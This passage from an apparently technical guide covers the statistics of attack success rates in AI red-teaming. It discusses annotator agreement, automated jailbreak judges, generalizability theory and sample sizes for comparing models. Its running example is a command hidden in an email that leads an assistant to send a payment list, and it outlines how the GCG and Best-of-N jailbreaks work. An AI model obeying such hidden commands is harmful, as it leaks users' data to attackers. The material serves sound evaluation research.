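In the email test, the tester and the colleague agree on eight of the ten transcripts, so $P_o$ is 0.8. The tester labels 80% of the transcripts "success" and the colleague 60%. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, both would say "success" 48% of the time and both would say "failure" 8% of the time, so $P_e$ is 0.56. Kappa is 0.24/0.44, or about 0.55.

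Both versions of agreement need two labels on the same transcript. The tester working alone has only one, so they can't calculate kappa, and the ten labels don't show whether this tester is stricter or more lenient than other people.

The tester could shuffle the transcripts and relabel them a few weeks later without looking at the first labels. The two sets will differ wherever exactly one of them contains a slip. If slips happen independently at a rate *e*, that share is 2*e*(1 − *e*), so a tester who changes one label in ten has a slip rate of about 5%. Relabelling takes little effort and is worth doing, although ten transcripts are too few to measure a slip rate, and the tester may remember them. But it can't show where the tester sets the threshold for success. A tester who counts drafts as successes the first time will probably do so again, and could agree perfectly with the earlier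 labels while having a specificity of 0.5.

A blind second labelling can change an attack success rate considerably. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), five red-teamers at the research organisation FAR.AI labelled 600 jailbreak attempts to check an automated judge. They first compared their labels on ten shared examples and refined their instructions. Each of the 600 responses then got one main label, and a second annotator also labelled a fifth of them. Agreement between annotators was high, with a kappa of 0.80.

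The automated judge disagreed with the main label on 84 of the 600 responses. Reviewers who could see neither the original label nor the judge's verdict relabelled those 84 and overturned 18 of the original human labels, 16 of them from success to failure. The effect was largest for GPT-5.5. In a random sample of 100 attempts against it, the annotators had originally found five successes, and none remained after the relabelling.

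The relabelling covered only the responses where the annotator and the judge disagreed, so every change brought the human labels closer to the judge's. The other 516 responses may contain mistakes that both made, and rechecking those could only have lowered the agreement. The final agreement of 89% therefore probably makes the judge look slightly better than it is.

### Eight automated judges and one author

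Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how much a success rate depends on the judging alone. They first read 76 red-teaming papers to see how researchers decide what counts as harmful. Only five papers developed their own definition, and 23 gave none. Most of the others adopted one from earlier work or relied on their classifier or AI judge.

They then collected responses from two small open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. One attack, GCG, adds a string of odd-looking text to each request to make the model comply. The first author labelled all 1,040 responses to this attack, using a rule written after practising on 520 responses from an earlier run and fixed before the labelling began.

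The rule for counting an attack as a success depends on the severity of the request. For weapons or hacking, the model only has to agree and provide steps, even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news or insults, the response must plausibly cause harm, so an obvious joke doesn't count. When one model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but gave a recipe for sauce, the author labelled the attack a failure.

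Eight automated judges then assessed the same responses. One was a program that counts a response as a success if it contains none of 37 typical refusal phrases. Three were classifiers built to detect harmful text, and four used GPT-4o with prompts from published papers. The table compares their verdicts with the author's labels (48 successes and 992 failures). The rates combine both models.

| Judge | Success rate | Successes missed (of 48) | Failures counted as successes (of 992) | Kappa |
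|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 4.6% | | | |
| Refusal phrases | 6.5% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.3% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 3.2% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.8% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
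| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.5% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

The judges' attack success rates for the individual models ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The lowest and highest rates both came from the same 520 Llama 3 responses, for which the author's labels gave 5.0%. Two of the judges also disagreed about which model was more vulnerable, while the author found little difference between them.

A judge can get the right success rate while mislabeling individual attempts. GPT-4o, using a scale without criteria, matched the author's 4.6% exactly, but it missed a third of the author's successes and counted an equal number of other attempts as successes. A tester who compared only the two rates would have concluded that the judge was excellent.

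OpenAI Moderation's results show why kappa is more useful than simple agreement. Its labels matched the author's on 92% of the responses, but labelling every response "failure" would have matched on 95%. Its kappa was only 0.21.

The eight judges unanimously rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses and unanimously accepted ten. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses the author had labelled successes. Someone who accepted every unanimous verdict could still report any success rate from 1.0% to 11.7%, depending on how they labelled those 112.

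Some of the disputes came from different definitions of harm. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 successes it missed were responses to requests for misinformation. Other disputes came from errors, as when the same tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. When GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5 under one of the prompts, the rate was 4.6% counting scores of 3 or higher and 1.3% counting only 5s.

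Wan and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one person for all the human labels is a weakness of their design. They call these labels "one explicit reference" and say that other annotators, or a different rule, could produce different labels for some responses. The kappas in the table therefore measure how closely each judge agrees with the first author, and another person's labels could have changed the order of the judges. Someone who counted any fake news article as a success, however silly, would probably have agreed more with the program that looks for refusal phrases.

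The author's error rate also matters more than usual because successes were rare. If the author mislabelled 1% of the true failures, about ten of the 48 successes would be false. The errors probably weren't spread evenly. Wan and colleagues found that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work but may believe an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. A written rule doesn't remove that kind of error, because the annotator lacks the knowledge to apply it.

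### How many raters are enough?

If several people label every transcript, the average of their labels is more reliable than any one person's labels. Charles Spearman and William Brown independently worked out how much more reliable in 1910, while studying psychological tests.

Suppose the labels vary for two reasons: the transcripts really differ, which contributes a variance *T*, and raters make individual errors, which contribute *E*. The *reliability* of one rater is the share of the variation that comes from the transcripts:

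$$r = \frac{T}{T+E}.$$

Averaging *k* raters leaves *T* alone and divides *E* by *k*, provided their errors are independent. The reliability of the average is then

$$r_k = \frac{T}{T + E/k} = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

| Raters | Reliability of the average, if one rater has 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.91 |

The first few raters improve reliability most. Going from one to three adds 0.25, and the next seven together add only 0.16. For yes-or-no labels, kappa can roughly substitute for *r*, so three raters who agree as well as the tester and the colleague (0.55) would have a combined reliability of about 0.78.

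The formula measures the raters' consistency, not their correctness, so it counts any mistake they all share as a real difference between transcripts. If ten colleagues all learned from the same tester that drafts count as successes, their ratings will have very high reliability but give the wrong attack success rate. Adding raters helps with personal thresholds only if the raters didn't learn those thresholds from one another.

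People who test AI models often collect three to five labels per item and keep only the majority verdict. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) found that even five to ten responses per item are often not enough to detect reliably that one model is better than another.

Labels cost money, so researchers have to choose between more items and more raters per item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off using real datasets in which many people had rated the same items, mostly for how toxic or offensive they were. They simulated two models, one slightly worse than the other by design, and checked how many labels a tester would need to detect the difference. For every dataset, 1,000 labels in total were enough on at least one performance measure, and often far fewer were enough.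 The cheapest design that detected the difference almost always had more than ten raters per item.

Not every test needs ten raters. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a plain-language account of the research, Korn and Welty (2026) explain that the number depends on what the tester wants to know. If the question is whether a model matches the majority's verdict, adding items usually helps more than adding raters, but only more raters can reveal the range of opinion. The email test is closer to the first case, since whether the assistant sent the payment list is hardly a matter of opinion. A test of whether a response is manipulative or demeaning is closer to the second.

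These simulations were still too optimistic because they treated every label as if it came from a new person. In practice, each rater labels many items and applies the same threshold to all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) takes this into account. One of its datasets contains 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. The paper compares resampling raters separately for each conversation, which breaks the link between one person's labels, with resampling whole raters and keeping all their labels together.

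Keeping each rater's labels together made the evidence weaker. With 5,000 labels, the p-value for a difference in accuracy between two models (the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if they were equally accurate) rose from 0.019 to 0.045. On another measure, the number of raters needed per conversation rose from 40 to 100. The effect was stronger in a dataset of social media comments, where the same few people labelled comments in batches of 20. When the simulation accounted for the batches, a tester needed 2,500 labels instead of 500 to detect a difference in accuracy.

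A rater is a cluster, just as a scenario is, so 100 labels by one person contain less information about how people in general would judge the transcripts than 100 labels by 100 people. How much variation between raters adds to that between scenarios and attempts depends on the size of each variance component.

### An automated judge is also one rater

Replacing the tester with an AI judge makes labelling easier, but it doesn't solve the problem of the single annotator. One model with one prompt labels every transcript, so even 10,000 transcripts are judged by one threshold, as they would be with one person. Larsen's judge was also inconsistent, sometimes giving identical texts different labels. But even perfect consistency would show only that the judge's labels are repeatable, which a person could also show by relabelling the same transcripts.

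In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) measured how far the threshold moves when only the judge's instructions change. Zhang wrote twelve prompts, all defining harm as specific, usable information that would enable the harmful behaviour. The prompts varied in whether they told the judge to assess each claim separately or the response as a whole, and in whether they gave the judge an expert persona. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used all twelve prompts to judge six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench.

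The measured rate of harmful responses for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge prompt, even though the responses were identical. The Wilson intervals around those two figures are about 10% to 17% and 33% to 42%. Most of the difference came from wording. Three prompts with the same structure and the same kind of persona gave 13.3%, 15.3% and 33.3%. The strictest of them called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", while the other two used phrases like "senior AI safety evaluator". A researcher would probably choose between such phrases without much thought.

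For GPT-4.1, the same twelve prompts moved the rate by only 2.1 points. Verdicts on copyright requests, such as asking for the text of a song, swung by almost 40 points between prompts, but no other category swung by more than 5.4. People also disagree about how closely a model may paraphrase a protected text, so the wording of the prompt probably matters most where the definition of harm is least clear. Zhang had no human labels to compare with, so the experiment can't show which prompt is right.

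*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human annotators, who scored 6,642 responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful). The comparison covered five attacks and four open models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were only slightly more accurate than chance. Their accuracy also varied with the attack and the model. The HarmBench classifier correctly labelled 45% of Llama 3.1's responses to plain requests, compared with 58% for a larger Gemma model.

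Judges did much better in Wan and colleagues' experiment, where they agreed with the author on 92% to 98% of the responses, and FAR.AI's figure was 89%. Most of the gap comes from which responses people labelled. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people saw only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. Wan and colleagues' figures also fall when only the hard cases are counted. OpenAI Moderation was right about 92% of all the responses but wrong about roughly two thirds of the 112 disputed ones. The coin-flip result therefore describes fairly how judges handle responses that another judge has already flagged as harmful, but it understates how well they handle responses in general.

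Using several judges doesn't solve this. On some requests in the audit, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. When all the other judges mislabelled a response, the remaining one usually did too. The Spearman-Brown formula requires independent errors, but judges that learned from similar data don't make them.

An attack can also benefit from a judge's mistakes without producing anything harmful. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the audit, makes small random changes to a request, collects up to 10,000 responses, and succeeds if the judge accepts any of them. A judge with a 4% false-positive rate would accept at least one of 50 harmless responses 87% of the time. In one of the audit's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correcting for false positives and the lowest after.

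The correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of accepted responses that really are harmful. This removes the false successes but doesn't add back the successes the judge missed. In Wan and colleagues' data, the HarmBench classifier accepted 33 responses, and the author agreed with 27 of them. Multiplying by its precision lowers the rate from 3.2% to 2.6%, further from the author's 4.6%. Rogan and Gladen's formula recovers the 4.6% because it also uses the judge's sensitivity. Measuring sensitivity requires people to label some of the responses the judge rejected. The audit skipped this step because most of those responses were plain refusals.

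## How do the sources of uncertainty add up?

The 80% from the email test depends on the scenario, the annotator and luck in the ten attempts. A margin of error that covers only one of these is too small, so the tester needs a way to combine all three.

School exams pose the same problem. A pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil's writing ability, the question, the marker and the day. Classical test theory, the older approach in psychology, puts everything except the pupil's true score into a single error term. Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced *generalizability theory*, a method for separating these sources of error, in a 1963 article and a 1972 book. Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook is now a standard guide to it.

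The theory leaves it to the user to define error by deciding which conditions could change from one repetition of the test to the next (Lee and Harris, 2025, *Reliability in Educational Measurement*). Cronbach's book says that people who rely on a score rarely care about the particular questions or examiner, because others would have served just as well (quoted in Shavelson and Webb, 1981, *Generalizability Theory*).

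### A label as a sum of effects

Suppose the company would have accepted any realistic email as the scenario and any trained employee as the annotator. Each label in the email test is then one of a huge number that the company could equally well have collected. The label that annotator $a$ gives to attempt $k$ at scenario $s$ is

$$X_{sak} = \mu + \nu_s + \nu_a + \nu_{sa} + e_{sak}.$$

$\mu$ is the success rate averaged over all acceptable scenarios and annotators, which is what the company wants to know. The scenario effect $\nu_s$ is how far this scenario's rate is above or below that average, and the annotator effect $\nu_a$ is how lenient or strict this annotator is in general. The term $\nu_{sa}$ covers leniency that appears only in some scenarios, such as the tester's habit of counting drafts as successes, which makes no difference in a scenario where the assistant never writes drafts.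 The remainder, $e_{sak}$, is mostly luck in the attempt and the annotator's slips.

If the effects are unrelated to one another, their variances add up. Each variance is a *variance component*. Averaging reduces the components at different speeds, and the rule in Brennan's teaching module *Generalizability Theory* (1992) is to divide each one by the number of conditions that the average covers. With $n_s$ scenarios, $m$ attempts at each, and $n_a$ annotators who all label every transcript, the error variance of the attack success rate (ASR) is roughly

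$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}} = \frac{\sigma^2_s}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_a}{n_a} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sa}}{n_s n_a} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_s m}.$$

The number of attempts, $m$, appears only in the last term, so more attempts reduce only the luck term. The number of annotators doesn't appear in that term, because extra annotators read the same transcripts and can't average out what the assistant happened to do. They do average out slips, which the formula ignores. With one annotator, the scenario and luck terms together are the design effect in another form.

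Looking at the components separately can show how to reduce error with fewer ratings. For one performance assessment, Brennan estimated in *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment* a variance of 0.003 for differences in strictness between raters and 0.493 for the tendency of different people to do well on different tasks. Five tasks with three raters gave an error variance of 0.13, while ten tasks with one rater gave 0.08 with a third fewer ratings.

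### A planning table for the email test

To plan a larger test, the tester needs a value for each source of uncertainty. As an illustration, suppose that hidden commands succeed 60% of the time on average, and that success rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across scenarios and 8 points across annotators. Two annotators would then typically differ by about nine points.

The arithmetic is easiest in squared percentage points. A label that is 1 in 60% of cases and 0 otherwise has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, or 2,400 squared points. Scenarios account for 25² = 625 of this and annotators for 8² = 64, which leaves 1,711 for luck. To keep the example simple, it has no $\nu_{sa}$. One scenario with ten attempts and one annotator then has an error variance of

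$$\frac{625}{1} + \frac{64}{1} + \frac{1711}{10} = 860,$$

and the square root of 860 is about 29 points.

| Scenarios | Attempts at each | Annotators | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 29 points |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 27 points |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 17 points |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 12 points |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 points |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 9 points |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 7 points |

Ninety more attempts at the invoice scenario lower the error by less than three points. Spreading the original ten attempts over ten scenarios lowers it by twelve points and takes no extra computing time or labelling, although someone has to write nine more emails.

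The best way to reduce the error changes as the test grows. With one scenario, a second annotator would hardly help, because the scenario contributes 625 of the 860 squared points of variance and the annotator only 64. With ten scenarios and ten attempts at each, the total variance is 144, and the annotator's 64 is the largest part. Adding more scenarios with the same annotator would never bring the error below 8 points.

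### Which conditions count as fixed

The table assumes that the company wants to know about emails in general and would accept any trained annotator. Someone with a narrower question can treat a condition as *fixed*, which means that it would stay the same in every repetition. Its effect is then part of what the rate is meant to measure, and its variance drops out of the error. With one scenario, one annotator and the same components as before, the standard errors are:

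| What the rate is meant to describe | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| This invoice, as this tester labels it | 13 points | 4 points |
| This invoice, whoever labels it | 15 points | 9 points |
| Emails in general, as this tester labels them | 28 points | 25 points |
| Emails in general, whoever labels them | 29 points | 27 points |

The Wilson interval of 49% to 94% for eight successes in ten attempts applies to the question in the top row. If the tester treated even the ten attempts as fixed, the error would be zero, because the rate would describe only those ten transcripts.

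Narrowing the question always makes a test look more reliable. In one of Brennan's examples, an investigator, Smith, has people write three essays on different topics, and two raters mark each essay. Smith wants to know how well these people write in general, and the scores have a reliability of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. A colleague, Jones, wants to know only how well they write on these three topics, and gets 0.88 from the same scores. Both figures are correct, but Jones's doesn't apply to how the same people would do on a fourth topic.

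NIST draws the same distinction for benchmark scores. In its guidance document *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on the fixed questions *benchmark accuracy* and performance on all similar questions *generalized accuracy*. They tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the intervals are wider than necessary because the formula counts differences between questions as error even though the questions are fixed. A red teamer with one scenario usually makes the opposite mistake, calculating an interval for that scenario and then drawing conclusions about scenarios in general.

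Keller and colleagues also fitted *generalized linear mixed models*, which are regressions for yes-or-no outcomes that give each question its own difficulty, drawn from a common distribution. These regressions need more assumptions than simple averages but give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. They also split the variation into a part between questions and a part within them, and this split can differ even when the averages agree. The tested models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about small tables and a set of problems asking whether logical arguments are valid. According to NIST, the models were more consistent on each table problem, but the table problems differed more from one another. Repeating questions would therefore be more useful for the logic set, and adding new ones more useful for the tables.

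### Why the email test can't supply its own components

All ten labels in the email test contain the same scenario effect and the same annotator effect, so the data show only the sum of the average rate and these two effects. The 80% could come from an average rate of 50%, an unusually easy invoice (+25 points) and a lenient tester (+5). It could also come from an average rate of 90%, a hard invoice (−15) and the same tester. Another thousand attempts with the same invoice and tester would not show which explanation is right. The tester can estimate only the luck, and that estimate also includes the tester's slips.

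Adding a second scenario and a second annotator helps only if the tester can separate their effects. If the colleague writes and labels a job application while the tester keeps the invoice, any difference between the two rates could come from the emails or the people. Having both people label the transcripts from both scenarios separates the effects. Statisticians call this a *crossed* design. Brennan recommends it because its results can also predict how other designs would perform, including less laborious ones in which each person labels only some of the transcripts.

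Repeated scoring can also fail without anyone noticing. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had AI judges score each answer three times to measure how much their scores varied. At first, 99.8% of the repeated scores were exact copies because the server was returning stored responses instead of running the judge again, which would have made the judges look almost perfectly consistent.

A tester with one scenario can still take the missing components from someone else's study. Generalizability theory has always worked in two stages: a *G study* estimates the components, and a *D study* uses them to predict the error of a particular design. Brennan's Jones never collects any essays and simply uses Smith's estimates. (Qiu's method of borrowing a correlation from other AI systems is the same idea with one component.)

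The planning table's standard deviation of 25 points between scenarios is a plausible figure to borrow, if slightly optimistic. The standard deviation was 30 points for Claude Haiku 4.5's misbehaviour rates across the UK AI Security Institute's 11 environments, and about 28 for Claude Opus 4's leak rates under eight different goals. There is less evidence on variation between annotators. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate varied over a range of 24 points across Zhang's twelve judge prompts, which for twelve values usually means a standard deviation of about 7, but GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points across the same prompts. None of these studies tested commands hidden in emails.

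With the borrowed components, the email test has an error variance of 860 squared points. That is the variance of an average over 2,400/860 = 2.8 independent attempts with a variance of 2,400 each, so the tester can put 2.8 attempts and a rate of 80% into the Wilson formula. The interval for emails in general is then 28% to 98%. It would be 39% to 96% if the standard deviation between scenarios were half as large (12.5 points), and 20% to 98% if it were 35 points. The lower end depends heavily on the borrowed standard deviation, but all three intervals reflect the uncertainty about emails in general better than 49% to 94%, which assumes that scenarios don't differ.

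### What studies of AI tests have found

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied the method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Four AI models answered 36 prompts, and three AI judges rated each of the 141 usable responses safe or unsafe several times, with differently worded instructions. Messing then calculated how much each source contributed to the uncertainty of the average safety score.

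| Source | Share of the error variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judges | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording | 12.4% |

The wording of the instructions on its own and random variation between repeated ratings each contributed less than 0.5%. The judges mattered most partly because the test averaged over 141 responses but only three judges. Similarly, the annotator becomes the largest source of error in the planning table once there are ten scenarios. MMLU needs no judge because it is a set of multiple-choice questions with an answer key, and there differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the error variance.

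Messing also used the components to compare designs. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error of the AILuminate score by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repetitions with the same three judges would cost 120 times as much as using one of each, and would cut the standard error by only about another 5%.

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), the variance between two runs of the same judge was about 13 times smaller than the variance between judges. Running the same judge again is therefore a poor substitute for adding a second judge.

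Ignoring these sources makes intervals much too narrow. In Messing's safety test and a test that rated political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the real uncertainty was two to three times as large as reported. More data can make this worse. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers, 95% intervals from one judge with one prompt were right only 78% of the time once the sample reached 2,000 comparisons. The larger sample estimated that judge's average more precisely, but that average differed from the average over all the judges and prompts. Some developers calculate intervals only from repeated runs of the same tasks, and Messing says readers should treat such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty. The Wilson interval for the invoice is one of these.

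Anand found a similar limit when a test is meant to tell AI systems apart. In 350,000 judgments of the quality of AI answers, some judges favoured particular systems, and adding questions does not average this out if there is only one judge. On the benchmark MT-Bench, a single-judge test could not reach a reliability above 0.60, however many questions it had. That limit comes from nine judges, one of them deliberately weak, and it rose to 0.80 when Anand counted only the six current models among them. The benchmark's reliability therefore depends on which judges the researcher considers acceptable, but according to Anand, no published work states which ones those are.

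These studies often don't measure how much scores vary across scenarios. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) tests SimpleAudit, a tool in which one AI model questions a second while a third judges the conversation. The model under test explained the largest share of the variation in safety scores (0.52), followed by the questioner (0.28) and the judge (0.25). (Each share excludes the variation explained by the other two, so they add up to more than 1.) All the tests used the same eight Norwegian scenarios. Estimating how much the scores depend on the scenarios would have taken many more sets of scenarios and far more runs than the researchers had the resources for. They also report that scores settle to within about a point after ten runs, but those runs reused the same eight scenarios, so this doesn't show how much scores would change with different ones.

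### One safety score for each model

A single composite score for how safe a model is would be convenient for regulators and customers. Generalizability theory can test whether such a score is worth having, using the *generalizability coefficient*:

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{models}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{models}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}.$$

The coefficient's numerator is the variance between models in their true averages over all acceptable conditions. The error variance here includes only effects that change how models compare with one another, so a benchmark that is equally hard for every model adds nothing to it. A coefficient of 1 means the observed differences between models are entirely real, and 0 means they are all noise.

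Shavelson and Webb describe a psychiatric study from the 1970s that resembles the email test. Two interviewers each spoke to 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored every interview for signs of anxiety. The interviewers drew out the behaviour, as the scenario does, and the raters judged it, as the annotator does. True differences between survivors had a variance of 1.84, and differences in what the interviewers learned from the same survivor had a variance of 1.82. With one interviewer and one rater, the coefficient was 0.33. By the same formula, adding a second rater would raise it only to 0.40, while adding a second interviewer instead would raise it to 0.48. With two of each, it was 0.56.

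*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) calculated the coefficient for AI safety scores. It tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through each of three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. A *scaffold* is the software around a model that, for example, lets it work in several steps or splits a task between several copies of it. The benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5%.

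For a composite score over the four benchmarks, the coefficient was 0.25, with a 95% interval of 0 to 0.88. It was low mainly because the models' relative positions changed from one benchmark to the next. Gringras concludes that such a score should not decide whether a company may release a model. That seems right, but the interval is too wide to show that a composite score is useless, since it runs from zero to values that would count as very good.

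Gringras estimated that 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds would raise the coefficient to 0.51. Almost all of the gain comes from tripling the benchmarks, since the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.50 for that alone. By the same formula, reaching 0.8 would take nearly 50 benchmarks. These projections are based on the estimate of 0.25, which is uncertain and also changed a lot with the analysis. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 when Gringras used a method that could include a sixth model with missing data, and 0 in the data before exclusions.

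The coefficient is so uncertain because it comes from only five models. The 60,112 responses make each model's score on each benchmark precise, but they don't add any models. The interval may also be too narrow, because Gringras calculated it by resampling the models while keeping the same four benchmarks.

### How uncertain the components are

This problem affects every use of the method. Shavelson and Webb call the estimated variance components the "Achilles heel" of generalizability theory, and Cronbach and colleagues had already warned in 1972 that they are unstable in samples of the usual size. If a study has $n$ scenarios whose rates follow a roughly normal distribution, the standard error of the estimated variance, as a share of the true variance, is about

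$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}}.$$

With ten scenarios this is 47%, and with three annotators it is 100%. Getting it down to 20% takes 51 scenarios.

If the tester's 25 points came from an earlier study with ten scenarios, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would be about 17 to 46 points. Three annotators are enough to show that people disagree, but they give a very imprecise estimate of how much. If the 8 points came from three annotators, the interval would be about 4 to 50 points, and 50 is the largest standard deviation that rates between 0 and 100% can have.

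Separating more sources of uncertainty makes the estimates less precise. The usual method calculates the variance between scenarios by subtracting other estimates, which have errors of their own. Smith (1978), in *Sampling Errors of Variance Components in Small Sample Multifacet Generalizability Studies*, used simulations to study how unstable the results are in small studies. One of Smith's formulas, quoted by Shavelson and Webb, implies that the variance between the people being tested, which matters most, is usually harder to estimate than the residual variance. Anand's data fit this, since even with 42 AI systems, the interval for the variance between systems was wider than the estimate itself. The smallest difference the test could detect depends only on the error components, and it was known to within about 7%.

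The subtraction can give a negative estimate, although a variance cannot be negative. Cronbach and colleagues suggested replacing negative estimates with zero. Shavelson and Webb call this reasonable, though it biases the other estimates that depend on it. They find a Bayesian analysis more attractive because it rules out negative values. With few scenarios, however, the Bayesian result depends heavily on the analyst's prior beliefs about how much scenarios differ.

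If the true standard deviation between scenarios is between 17 and 46 points, the standard error for a test with one scenario and ten attempts is between 24 and 47 points. Even the lower end is almost twice the 13 points that the tester gets by treating the invoice and the annotator as fixed.

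## Can the rate show that one model or attack is worse than another?

Suppose the company is thinking of switching its email assistant to a new AI model. In the invoice scenario, the new model obeys the hidden command in five of ten attempts, and the old model obeyed it in eight of ten. With so few attempts, the drop in attack success rate (ASR) from 80% to 50% is only weak evidence that the new model is safer.

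*Fisher's exact test*, which the statistician Ronald Fisher devised in the 1930s, calculates how easily luck could produce such a gap. If the two models are equally likely to obey, the 13 successes landed at random among the 20 attempts. There are 77,520 ways to place them, and 13,560 of these give the old model eight or more. Doubling the share, to allow for equally uneven splits in the other direction, gives

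$$P = 2\times\frac{\binom{10}{8}\binom{10}{5}+\binom{10}{9}\binom{10}{4}+\binom{10}{10}\binom{10}{3}}{\binom{20}{13}} = 0.35.$$

Two equally vulnerable models would therefore produce a gap this large about a third of the time. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if this probability is below 0.05. Attacks succeeded eight times against the old model, so the difference would have been significant only if they had succeeded at most twice against the new one.

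The result doesn't show that the models are equal either. If we combine their two Wilson intervals, the old model's true rate could be anywhere from 11 points below the new one's to 60 points above it.

### How many attempts a comparison needs

A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. If the true rates are 80% and 50%, ten attempts with each model will produce a significant result only 13% of the time. Any significant result will also exaggerate the true 30-point difference, because the observed gap must be at least 50 points to be significant with so few attempts.

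In Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language model tests, there is a formula for planning a comparison. For two models in one scenario, it becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\bigr]}{(p_A-p_B)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts with each model, 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For rates of 80% and 50%, this gives 36 attempts. A common refinement, which calculates the false-alarm threshold as if both models had the same rate, gives 39. Fisher's test is stricter and needs about 45.

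| True rates | Attempts with each model (refined formula) |
|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 10 |
| 80% and 50% | 39 |
| 80% and 70% | 294 |
| 10% and 5% | 435 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,673 |

Small rates are the hardest to compare, and well-defended models usually have small rates. Kaur calculates that AdvBench would detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% only 23% of the time, and HarmBench only 19%. A test with 299 prompts can show that a single model's rate is below 1%, but showing that one model's rate is half another's at that level requires more than ten times as many prompts for each model.

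Comparing several models also makes false alarms more likely. A list of 16 models contains 120 pairs, so if all the models were equally safe, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about six "significant" differences.

### What the shared scenario cancels

The tester was right to give both models the same invoice. Had the new model faced a calendar invitation instead, a lower rate might only have meant that the invitation contained a weaker attack. To see how much the shared scenario helps, split model $M$'s success rate in scenario $s$ into three parts:

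$$p_{Ms} = \mu_M + h_s + r_{Ms}.$$

Here $\mu_M$ is the model's average over all scenarios, $h_s$ is how much easier or harder this scenario makes the attack against every model, and $r_{Ms}$ is how this particular model reacts to it beyond that. The difference between models A and B is then

$$p_{As}-p_{Bs} = (\mu_A-\mu_B) + (r_{As}-r_{Bs}).$$

The scenario's difficulty $h_s$ cancels, but each model's particular reaction to the scenario remains. If the old model is unusually trusting of invoices, the gap reflects that as well as the difference in general safety. Running more attempts gives a more precise estimate of the sum of the two brackets but doesn't separate them.

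Miller expresses the same idea through the correlation between two models' scores. If both models find the same questions hard, subtracting one score from the other removes much of the noise. Suppose each model's success rate has a standard deviation of 25 points across emails, as in the planning table for the email test, and the correlation between the models is 0.5. The variance of the difference is

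$$25^2+25^2-2\times0.5\times25\times25 = 625,$$

half of what it would be without the correlation. (Miller's own example puts the saving at a third, but the formula gives a half.) The standard deviation of the difference is therefore still 25 points. Even if the tester ran the invoice a million times and found a gap of exactly 30 points, that would be only 1.2 standard errors from zero as an estimate of the gap for emails in general. This is also why the ranking of two models can reverse from one scenario to the next.

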